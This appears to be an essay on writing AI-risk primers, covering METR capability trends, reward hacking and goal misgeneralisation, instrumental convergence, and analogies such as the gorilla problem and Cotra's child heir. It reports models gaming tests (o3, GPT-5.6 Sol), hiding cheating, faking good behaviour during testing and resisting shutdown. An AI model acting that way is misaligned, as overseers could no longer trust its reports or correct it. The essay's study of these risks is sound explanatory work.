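Projections can go out of date just as fast. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page by dmccreary, started from 5 hours in November 2025 and projected 10 hours for June 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February. Criticisms of forecasts can go out of date too. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, by tdo (2025), a commenter noted that GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks with 80% success, while *AI 2027*'s curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and couldn't see how any model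 would close that gap by then. None did, but Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 is four hours.

The newest figures are also the least certain. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a system's limit, METR needs tasks that the system fails, and it was running out of them. METR (2026) had already described the set as "nearly saturated" in February. The long tasks are also hard to time. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks it estimated would take people at least eight hours.

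METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

A writer can deal with this by giving a date and a range, and linking to the current chart. For example:

In February 2026, METR estimated that the best AI system could do about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The true figure could be from 5 to 66 hours. The figure for the best system three years earlier was about four minutes.

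This passage will still be true in five years, and the growth is so large that even the bottom of the range is impressive.

### "Capable of what?"

AISafety.info, which puts capability first, once opened its section for newcomers with "In recent years, we've seen AI systems grow increasingly capable." When the team asked for feedback in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, a commenter who was not an AI expert tried to read the section as if they knew nothing about the subject. The commenter asked "Capable of what?" and "What kind of systems?" The next sentence predicted superhuman skill in many fields, and the commenter wanted to know how AI would get there.

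The third sentence warned of disasters, including human extinction, if the systems' goals didn't match human values. The commenter thought this sentence would probably lose readers who didn't know the basics. It also changed the subject from what AI can do to what it might aim for, and readers had no example of either. The team found the criticism helpful and agreed that it could add some text and links, but it also had to keep the overview short. One comment can't show how many readers had the same trouble, but the questions are reasonable.

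Rodriguez answers them much better. She admits she finds "twice as fast" hard to picture, so she describes what changed. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. Two years later, according to Anthropic, it could build a whole workplace messaging app by itself. A year after that, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. A reader who has never heard of METR can understand all of these.

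But good examples only answer the question about capability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's measurements "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Something can be a big deal without being dangerous, and Witkin thinks METR's chart offers almost no evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying the same chart for signs that the AI boom will continue. They may accept both the measure and the trend, and respond by buying shares.

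The writer therefore needs another argument to connect capability to danger. Rodriguez argues that if each model helps build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that each is safe before they rely on it. This resembles one of the top three arguments in the AI Impacts poll, and it follows naturally from a trend. It still doesn't explain why an unchecked system would be dangerous, so a primer that opens this way has to discuss goals or misuse soon afterwards.

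None of the experiments by AI Impacts, Wilson, Hoes and Gilardi or Johanna isolates the effect of opening with a capability trend. Johanna's three articles all mentioned rapid progress, so comparing them can't show what effect that had. A useful test would show some readers a trend and others an unrelated chart, then ask separately how capable they expect AI to become and how dangerous they think it will be. If only the first answer differed between the groups, the trend would have persuaded readers that AI will be more capable without persuading them that it will be more dangerous.

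## Who is persuaded by an opening about misspecified goals?

A primer that opens with goal misspecification explains why AI systems might do things their makers don't want, which a capability trend doesn't explain. It typically describes a simple system that did something absurd to get a good score, such as the boat-racing AI that never finished its race, then argues that a far more capable system could fail in the same way with much worse results.

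### How a boat race went wrong

In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI agent (a system that chooses actions) to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people would see the goal as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so it used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, to maximize the agent's score.

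The agent ended up in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more than human players on average.

The score was a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what people care about. According to DeepMind (2020), designers use rewards like the ones for hitting targets because an agent learns faster if it gets some reward before it has ever finished a race. But such rewards can change which behaviour scores highest.

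A better optimiser can make this worse. Here are four imaginary agents, with invented scores:

| Agent | What it does | Points | Finishes the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps hitting the bank | 200 | No |
| B | Follows the course slowly | 700 | Yes, in last place |
| C | Races well | 1,000 | Yes, in first place |
| D | Circles in the lagoon | 1,200 | Never |

From A to C, more points mean better racing, and a developer who had seen only these agents would think the score worked well. The problem appears only with D, which is the best at getting points. In symbols, if T is what the developers want and P is the proxy, then T(finish) > T(circle) but P(circle) > P(finish). An agent without the skill to circle in the lagoon never reaches the point where T and P diverge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in large modern systems, where a high score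 accompanies real quality early in training but may not later.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed proxies in four simulations. In a traffic simulation, they wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models let a car join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car before it could join, which raised the average speed but meant the car never finished its journey. For example, if nine cars are doing 60 miles an hour and a tenth is standing still, the average is 54. If the tenth car joins and everyone slows to 50, the average falls to 50.

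The true result got worse in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell suddenly once the models passed a certain level of ability. So better optimisation often widens the gap between the proxy and the goal, but a primer shouldn't claim that it always does.

### A correct goal can still be learned wrongly

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its developers reward exactly the right thing, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. A reader who hears only about the boat doesn't learn this, and could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should have chosen a better score.

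*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent gets a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level, so running to the end also collected the coin. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but both goals had earned it during training, and the agent learned the wrong one.

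*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a system that has learned the wrong goal is still competent. By contrast, an agent that fell into a pit on unfamiliar levels would only need to become a better player. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better planning can make a wrongly learned goal worse, because the system pursues it more effectively.

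A medical example may work better for readers who don't care about games. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes models trained to identify pneumonia on chest scans. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero treats this as gaming a proxy. It also resembles the coin example, because a feature that correlated with the right answer in training stopped doing so elsewhere.

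### Recent models do it too

Developers still haven't solved the problem, though newcomers may assume they have because the boat example is now ten years old. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that several leading models sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of doing the work. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set.

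The boat-racing agent had no general knowledge of races, so its failure looks like a lack of understanding. That explanation doesn't work for o3. After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. This example is more useful in a primer than the boat because it shows that a system can correctly describe what people want and still do something else, which answers the common reply that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant.

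The problem can also distort measured capability trends. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in the same setup. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

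Research is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The training increased the rate of cheating by between 32% and 170%. *SpecBench* (2026) found less cheating in stronger models, though all of them cheated sometimes. One explanation is that a particular kind of training encourages cheating, while greater ability makes honest solutions easier to find. A writer can safely say that cheating has persisted through large gains in ability, but not that it increases with every new model.

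The tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also include situations that are familiar from office work and need no technical explanation. In one, a model works in customer service and must send every customer a link for rating its performance. A model that tries to get good ratings will send the link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. In another, a model that is short of its sales quota can reach it by recording a colleague's sale as its own.

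### From a bad score to a catastrophe

None of these examples comes close to an existential risk. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They argue that this will stop being true when systems become capable enough.

The argument concerns objectives that reward outcomes rather than particular actions. Such objectives are attractive because a developer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But this leaves the method up to the system, and a more capable system has more methods available. Suppose a company rewards an AI system for reducing power cuts. A weak system might repair faults sooner, but an extremely powerful one could also cut off everyone's electricity permanently, so that there was no supply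 left to interrupt.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, nearly any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To prevent this, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. An untrained robot, for example, mostly falls over. The danger therefore comes from competence, and they also prove that limiting a system's abilities by the right amount can make it both safe and useful.

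However, the proof assumes an agent that knows its environment well and always picks the plan with the highest expected score. Real systems are much less thorough, and nobody knows how closely future ones will resemble this agent.

Instrumental convergence supplies the next step, because it gives a system with almost any goal reasons to gain resources, keep running and prevent people from interfering. The reasons become clear when one compares systems that want quite different things:

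| Final goal | If people switch it off | If it gets more computers | If people change its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score points in a boat race | It scores no more points | It can search for better routes | It may stop scoring points |
| Prove theorems | It proves no more theorems | It can check more proofs | It may stop proving theorems |
| Increase a shop's sales | It sells nothing more | It can study more customers | It may stop selling |

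Each of these systems achieves more of its goal if it keeps running, has more computers and keeps the same goal, whether or not it fears death or enjoys power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes people's ability to override a system as an obstacle to the system's goal, whatever that goal is.

The argument shows that a system would have a reason to seek power, but not that the reason would be strong enough to matter. A system that answers one question and then stops has little reason to acquire a million computers. The argument is most convincing for systems that make long plans, pursue lasting goals and have a realistic chance of achieving them.

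Some evidence suggests that current systems don't pursue wrong goals so consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which is consistent, like a boat that always circles in the lagoon, and variance, which is inconsistent, like a boat that crashes somewhere different each time. As the models reasoned or acted for longer, variance made up a larger share of their errors. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

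This is a good reason to doubt that power-seeking would follow automatically from greater ability. But the researchers measured the share of errors that were inconsistent, and that share can rise even as a system makes fewer errors of both kinds. Hägele and colleagues also conclude that research on misspecified goals has become relatively more important, since it addresses consistent errors that come from training. Their results weaken the later steps of the argument more than they weaken the story of the boat.

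*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of tendencies that could lead people to lose control of AI. It rated the evidence for gaming rewards, misgeneralising goals and self-preservation as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the danger is unlikely. Most of the evidence suggests that AI systems have these tendencies, but it often comes from artificial tests that may not reflect ordinary use, and it covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

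Developers have documented misspecified goals many times, but the step from a wrong goal to seizing power still depends mainly on theory. A careful primer should therefore present the first step with more confidence than the second.

### Why not switch it off?

People can generally switch off one of today's AI systems if it misbehaves. The worry is about future systems, and a primer that doesn't explain how those differ will lose sensible readers at this point.

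To switch a system off in time, people have to notice the problem, be willing to act and be able to stop every copy. Each of these can fail. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advocacy group, reports that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months in 2026, and that OpenAI didn't notice until this caused a crash. People may also be unwilling to act if hospitals or banks depend on the system, and unable to stop every copy if some are running on computers they don't control.

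According to instrumental convergence, a capable system with a lasting goal would also have a reason to make all three more likely to fail. For example, it might behave well during testing because bad behaviour would get it switched off. The disagreement is mainly about this claim. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool without lasting goals has no reason to expect such behaviour, and so will consider the off switch an adequate answer.

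METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious. If OpenAI could detect and report cheating, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

### Why not fix the goal?

Developers often succeed in fixing misspecified goals. After the boat race, OpenAI suggested that an agent could learn by imitating people, who nearly all try to finish the course. It could also learn from people's feedback or from many similar games. These methods all help, but imitation doesn't show a system how to do what no person can do, and feedback depends on people recognising a good result.

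Another obvious solution is to tell the system not to cheat. METR tried this with o3 on a task where it cheated in 80% of runs. According to the figures Rogero reproduces, o3 still cheated in 80% of runs after the instruction "Please do not cheat", and in 70% after "Please do not reward hack". With 20 runs per instruction, that is a difference of two runs. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, however, explicit instructions substantially reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

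Developers can also penalise cheating during training, but only the cheating they detect, so the system may learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. METR cites evidence that this has happened and suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring instead. That works for flaws developers know about. Flaws become harder to fix as systems take on work that people can't easily check, which is also where a very capable system would be most valuable.

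Fixing an AI's goal works well when people can see that the goal is wrong and have time to try again. The argument for existential risk is about a case where both conditions might fail.

### What this opening asks of readers

A reader who starts with the boat example has to follow a long chain of reasoning before learning why it matters. If the chain had five steps and each kept 80% of the readers who reached it, only about a third would get to the end. Many of the others would mainly remember a funny story about a video game.

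Readers also need some interest in how developers train AI. "The agent maximised a proxy for the intended objective" is clear to a programmer, but most people would first need to know what an agent, a proxy and an objective are. Readers also need to believe already that AI could become far more capable. In small tests on the public, this kind of argument has had middling results.

The few studies of how machine-learning researchers react to an opening about misspecified goals are less encouraging than one might expect. These researchers should be the ideal audience, because they already understand how models are trained and have often seen a model exploit a bad score.

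### Which introductions did researchers like?

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, ran a pilot study with 28 researchers chosen at random from those with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers read or watched eight introductory pieces and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

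| Overall place | Piece | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | Ways of thinking about future AI systems |
| 2–3 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | What machine-learning researchers think about AI risk |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | A short case for language researchers |
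| 4–5 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Common misconceptions |
| 4–5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | A short warning about AI's goals |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | An overview of research |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | How models could develop dangerous goals |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | The full argument for existential risk |

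The pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith, which most fully explain how wrong goals could lead to disaster, came last. In their comments, researchers repeatedly said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. They wanted realistic claims, empirical evidence and authors who worked in AI.

The ratings measured how much people liked a piece, not whether it changed their minds, so they don't show that a primer for researchers should resemble Steinhardt's posts. Those posts barely mention alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Researchers could easily agree with them and carry on as before.

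The pieces differed in content as well as presentation. Carlsmith's piece may have come last because it is philosophical, because it argues for a more alarming conclusion, or because researchers found real flaws in its argument. One commenter on the study objected to the assumption that the arguments were right and only needed better framing. That objection is fair, since these readers know a great deal about AI and some may have had good reasons to disagree.

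Status could also explain some of the result. The participating researchers knew who had written each piece, and people often find a claim thoughtful when it comes from a respected colleague but speculative when it comes from a stranger. Status can't be the whole explanation, because Gates isn't an AI researcher and still came joint second, though participants may have been more polite about Gates's piece because Gates was running the study. A better test would give the same text to two groups under different authors' names.

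The exact ranking is also uncertain. When participants rated how much they liked each piece, Steinhardt's averaged 5.7 and Gates's averaged 5.4. A commenter calculated that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 29% of the time, although the calculation ignores that the same people rated both. All participants also received the pieces in the same suggested order, so earlier pieces could have affected the ratings of later ones.

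### What 97 interviews add

Earlier in 2022, Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to major conferences. They were split on both of the arguments Gates asked about: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

The researchers' objections closely resembled the questions newcomers ask. Some thought developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, catch it in testing, or design the objective so that it never arose. Others thought people or other AI systems would supervise a system closely enough to stop it from resisting shutdown. Some pointed out that people's goals conflict too, and that society copes with those conflicts.

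When Gates's team contacted the researchers it had interviewed five or six months later, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. These effects were self-reported, there was no control group, and a "lasting effect" needn't mean greater concern. Gates could also respond to each person's objections during the interview, whereas a primer can only address the objections its writer anticipates.

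The interviews suggest that belief in future capability also matters here. About 75% of participants said at some point that humanity would eventually build advanced AI, and those who accepted either argument were especially likely to say so. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, so fewer researchers probably doubt AI's future capability now.

Other doubts may have become easier to answer. Some researchers who weren't interested in working on alignment told Gates they would need to see examples of the risks in existing systems. Writers could offer the examples of the boat and the coin in 2022, and they can now cite tests of models that these researchers use every day. Nobody seems to have studied whether such tests persuade the researchers.

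### Tools or agents?

Field's survey of AI experts describes two worldviews that help explain why the same argument seems obvious to some researchers and silly to others. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect future systems to have drives for self-preservation and control.

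| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

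Field's summary gives 78% for the first statement, a trivial difference. Some experts must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, so a writer who assumes that sceptical experts don't care about safety will misjudge many of them.

Field's detailed results also show that only 21% of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though he reports this figure as the share who had heard of it. Since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, many experts seem to accept something like the conclusion without knowing the term. A primer can therefore explain the idea in ordinary words and mention the name later, if at all.

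People who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern could come first. Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

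No text clearly changed the experts' beliefs in Field's reading experiment, which gives little support to the idea that a short explanation will close the gap. The text they rated best, Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", came only joint fourth out of eight in the study by Gates and Burns. In Field's survey, it was the only text that mainly explained the alignment problem. The others were an older warning about other technologies, a dramatic scenario about the near future and a magazine article. An essay's rank can depend greatly on which texts researchers compare it with.

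Field's sample is also unlikely to be typical. Only about 10% of the people he contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship he took part in.

### Technical readers and everyone else

These studies are too weak to settle which opening works best on technical readers, but they suggest a sensible way to write for them. A primer could start with a recent test of a real model, describe exactly what the developers rewarded and what the model did, and link to the data. It could then explain why correcting the score or switching the system off might not always work, and identify which steps in the argument are still theoretical. This would keep the argument about goals and give researchers the evidence they said was missing.

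There is much less reason to write this way for the public. A researcher can understand a misspecified reward in one sentence, while someone who has only used a chatbot may need a page of explanation first. Researchers' preference for authors in their own field may also reflect professional loyalties that the public doesn't share. It is natural for people who run experiments to dislike speculation, but the public may accept an imagined story if it helps them understand what could happen.

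Both audiences need to hear why people might be unable to switch off a dangerous system, even if only one wants to know how developers trained it.

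## Do comparisons with humans and other species help newcomers?

A primer that opens with the gorilla comparison needs no technical terms, because readers already know that people decide what happens to gorillas. They only have to imagine AI getting as far ahead of people as people are ahead of gorillas, and think about who would then make the decisions. By contrast, most people need some explanation before a story about an AI exploiting the scoring in a boat-racing game worries them.

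Introductions to AI risk also compare AI training to human evolution, and to a child who inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. These comparisons support different steps of the usual case:

| Comparison | Who plays people | Who plays AI | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and other apes | The other apes | Humans | AI could gain power over people |
| Human evolution | Natural selection, in the role of the developers | Humans | AI's goals may not match ours |
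| The child heir | An eight-year-old | Adults who apply for a job | People may not notice mismatched goals before they hand over power |

Choosing one of the three comparisons is probably better than putting them all on one page, where readers would have to see themselves as apes, as natural selection and as an eight-year-old.

### The argument from chimpanzees

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humans owe their dominant position to abilities that other animals' brains lack. He says the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would likewise depend on machines that surpassed them. Russell (2019) calls this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible*. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) opens with the gorilla problem and adds that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to humans by chance, whereas people are building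 AI on purpose.

Carlsmith often uses the comparison when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. His shortest version has one premise, that advanced AI would be like a second species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic". A fuller version, with chimpanzees, would go like this:

1. People control what happens to chimpanzees because people think and coordinate better.
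2. Anything that thought and coordinated better than people would control what happens to people.
3. AI will think and coordinate better than people.
4. So AI will control what happens to people.
5. AI won't care enough about people to use this control well.
6. So things will go badly for people.

The catalogue by AI Impacts stops at roughly the fourth step, where AI is in control. A writer needs the fifth step to explain why that would be bad. Chimpanzees suffer because people want timber and farmland and few care enough about chimpanzees to go without, not because people hate them.

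The comparison supports only the second step, and it generalises from a single case. Other cases fit less well. Elephants, for example, are more intelligent than beetles but never came to dominate them. AI Impacts also lists the objection that people may dominate other animals because they communicate and store knowledge, not because each person is so clever. Bostrom's account already gives culture a large role. People could share complex thoughts and pass them on, farming then allowed populations to grow, and larger populations produced more ideas.

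If culture is what matters, AI would have to surpass billions of people with libraries, factories and armies, not just the cleverest person. This makes the third step harder to establish. It could still be true, because AI systems learn from much of what people have written, and many copies of one system can work together.

Another objection is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually regained independence. This is a fair reply to anyone who equates control with extinction. But people in different countries have similar abilities and need the same air and food, so the example can't show what would happen between people and something much more capable with quite different needs.

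The biggest difference between people's position with AI and chimpanzees' position with humans is that chimpanzees didn't design humans. If they had been able to choose what humans would care about, they might have chosen a deep concern for chimpanzees. People do have some influence over what AI systems aim for, an advantage that Bostrom and Russell both emphasise. The comparison with apes doesn't show whether people can use this influence well, which is the subject of the argument about misspecified goals.

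Longer works therefore add other arguments to the comparison. *AGI safety from first principles*, which is about 15,000 words long, starts from the idea of a second species but adds that AI systems will pursue large, long-term goals and that these goals won't match ours by default. Russell likewise moves on from gorillas to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved. He thinks AI researchers, governments or companies are very unlikely to respond to the gorilla problem by ending progress in AI, so people need to understand exactly why better AI might be bad.

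### Evolution and unwanted goals

Cotra uses human evolution to explain how a trained system could end up wanting something its developers never asked for. She imagines an AI system that developers train to design useful drugs. Early in training, a better understanding of chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the system develops a drive to understand chemistry and physics for its own sake. Something similar happened to people:

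| Human evolution | The drug-designing system |
|---|---|
| Natural selection favours creatures with many surviving offspring | Training favours systems whose drugs win people's approval |
| Allies and skills help people to raise offspring | Knowledge of chemistry and physics helps the system to design drugs |
| People come to value friendship and success | The system comes to value understanding |
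| People pursue careers even when this doesn't help them reproduce | The system pursues physics even when this doesn't help anyone |

The comparison with human evolution is useful because it is a real case. Natural selection produced humans, who are highly intelligent but don't try to have as many surviving children as they can. Anyone who claims that a system must want whatever its training selected for has to explain why humans don't want what evolution selected for. The game in which an AI ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin illustrates the same point, but readers can check the human example against their own lives.

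One case can show that something is possible, but not that it is likely. Natural selection was also unplanned and involved no checking of results, whereas developers can test a system, notice that it cares too much about physics and retrain it. In Cotra's story, this fails because the system works out what its developers want and pretends to want it too. Human evolution doesn't support that further claim about AI, since people have never had to hide their goals from natural selection.

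### The child who has to hire an adult

Cotra's other comparison is about checking whom to trust. An eight-year-old with no trusted adult inherits a company worth $1 trillion. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make a parent's decisions, without seeing any CVs or references. Some applicants are "Saints", who want to help. Others are "Sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child for now, or "Schemers", who want the money and power for themselves.

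The child can think of several tests, but the wrong people can pass all of them:

| Test | How a Sycophant passes | How a Schemer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask applicants to explain their plans | Has a bad plan that sounds good to a child | Says whatever will get the job |
| Hire the one who decides as the child would | Really does decide like an eight-year-old | Pretends to, until hired |
| Let each run the company for a while | Keeps the child happy and ignores the future | Behaves well until the trial is over |

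The child stands for the people who train a powerful AI system, and the hiring process stands for training, which searches through many possible systems and keeps one that performs well. Like the child, developers mostly judge by behaviour, and a system much more capable than they are might be able to fool them. The story thus helps explain how people trying to be careful could still give power to a system with the wrong goals, a step that the comparison with apes leaves out.

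Cotra says that the analogy isn't perfect. The applicants arrive with their characters already formed, whereas an AI system gets its goals from training, so the analogy would be closer if the child had raised the applicants. The story also assumes that some of the applicants are Schemers, but whether training would produce any is one of the main disagreements between Cotra's optimists and pessimists. Optimists tend to think that a Saint is the easiest kind of system for training to find, while pessimists tend to think it is a Schemer.

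Developers also have options that the child lacks. They can run the same test on a system thousands of times and reward one system for reporting another's bad behaviour. Cotra's pessimists reply that Schemers would find it more worthwhile to cooperate with each other. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells the story and uses it to introduce possible solutions, by considering how the child might tell the applicants apart.

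Of the three comparisons, the story of the orphaned child works best as a hook. A podcast summary, *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, opens with the story before explaining how it relates to AI.

### Can an analogy prove anything?

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the form of an argument by analogy: B leads to C, and A is similar enough to B in the relevant ways, so A leads to C. No two things are similar in every way, so the argument's strength depends on how well the writer can show that the similarities are relevant. A writer using the chimpanzee comparison would have to show that the gap in ability matters more than the fact that humans design AI.

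*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* refers readers to Matthew Barnett, who argues that people should largely stop relying on analogies when they discuss AI risk. He thinks analogies show almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave, but give people a detailed picture that feels like knowledge.

Barnett's strongest complaint is that people choose analogies for the feeling they produce. For example, Cotra repeated on a podcast a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He makes the same point about comparing training to evolution. He says a writer could instead compare it to what a person learns during one lifetime, and many children grow up to share the values their parents rewarded.

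The golden retriever is a good test of the chimpanzee comparison. Breeders selected dogs for friendliness over many generations and largely succeeded, which is some reason to hope that developers can do the same with AI. However, no breeder has had to control a dog more intelligent than himself. The dog comparison is more useful for judging whether people can shape another creature's goals than for judging what might happen if they fail, where the chimpanzee is the better guide.

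Barnett prefers direct claims about AI to analogies. He expects developers to train AI systems on human data, inspect and select them, and fit them into jobs that people do now, so that they become part of society instead of arriving like aliens. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One reply is that extrapolating without analogies still involves guesswork, because it depends on judgements about which trends matter and how long they will last.

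Reassuring analogies have the same weakness. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only stitch together pieces of text they have seen. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) accepts that these models are trained to reproduce patterns in text but points out that they can do more than this description suggests. A metaphor can therefore describe a system's training accurately and still mislead people about its abilities.

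The best defence of analogies is that they can explain a claim, even though they don't prove it. Comparing the heart to a pump helps a patient understand what a faulty valve does, but a doctor still needs a scan to find out whether the valve is faulty. Barnett accepts this use of analogies. It suits the opening of a primer, because readers have to understand a claim before they can judge the evidence for it.

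Problems arise when the writer never gets to the evidence. An honest version could state the comparison, say where it fails and use the failure to introduce the next point:

> People rarely mean chimpanzees harm, but people decide which forests to cut down. If AI systems become much more capable than us, they could make that kind of decision about us. Unlike the chimpanzees, we build these systems, so a lot depends on whether we can give them the goals we intend.

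### Aliens, robots and human motives

When Russell opens by comparing AI to a superior alien civilisation, he risks readers taking the comparison for science fiction. In a joke he uses in talks, the aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an automatic reply. The joke works on people who already believe that AI will surpass them. Others may feel that he brings in aliens because he has no better evidence.

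*AGI Farm*, a forum post about Carlsmith's essay, argues for talking about AI as another species, saying that animals are a safer choice because everyone has seen how people treat them. The argument is plausible, but the post offers no data. Few of the Americans who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction mentioned science fiction, but that statement didn't describe AI as a rival species.

These comparisons can also mislead readers into thinking that AI must have human motives. Apes and people want food, territory and safety because of how they evolved, but a computer program didn't evolve. Wilson's friends and family often objected that AI is just a machine without desires and asked why it would ever become malicious. He found that a short explanation of instrumental convergence often helped.

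Russell's example is a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. A primer that opens with chimpanzees could use this example to show that the conflict over what happens next carries over to AI, but traits such as greed or fear don't.

The child-heir story is more open to this objection because a schemer is a kind of person. Cotra reports that some optimists think the story treats AI too much like a human. They expect advanced systems to be more like tools, or to act largely out of habit, without long-term plans. These people understand the comparison and disagree with it, so clearer wording wouldn't change their minds.

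### What readers of the child-heir story reported

In Wilson's pilot study, 25 people read a three-minute explainer built on Cotra's story. Afterwards, 13 of them (52%) said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 14 (56%) said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. With a sample this small, the true figure for concern among similar readers could be from about a third to 70%.

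Before the explainer introduces the child, it says that AI companies are trying to build systems that surpass people in every domain, that many experts expect such systems to transform society, and that these systems will be dangerous by default unless safety research catches up. These claims, rather than the story, could have made readers more concerned. Wilson's other three texts had no story about a child, and their results weren't clearly better or worse.

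Wilson asked readers only afterwards whether their concern had changed, so they had to remember how concerned they had been a few minutes earlier. Readers whose opinion hadn't changed may still have reported more concern to be helpful, especially Wilson's friends and relatives.

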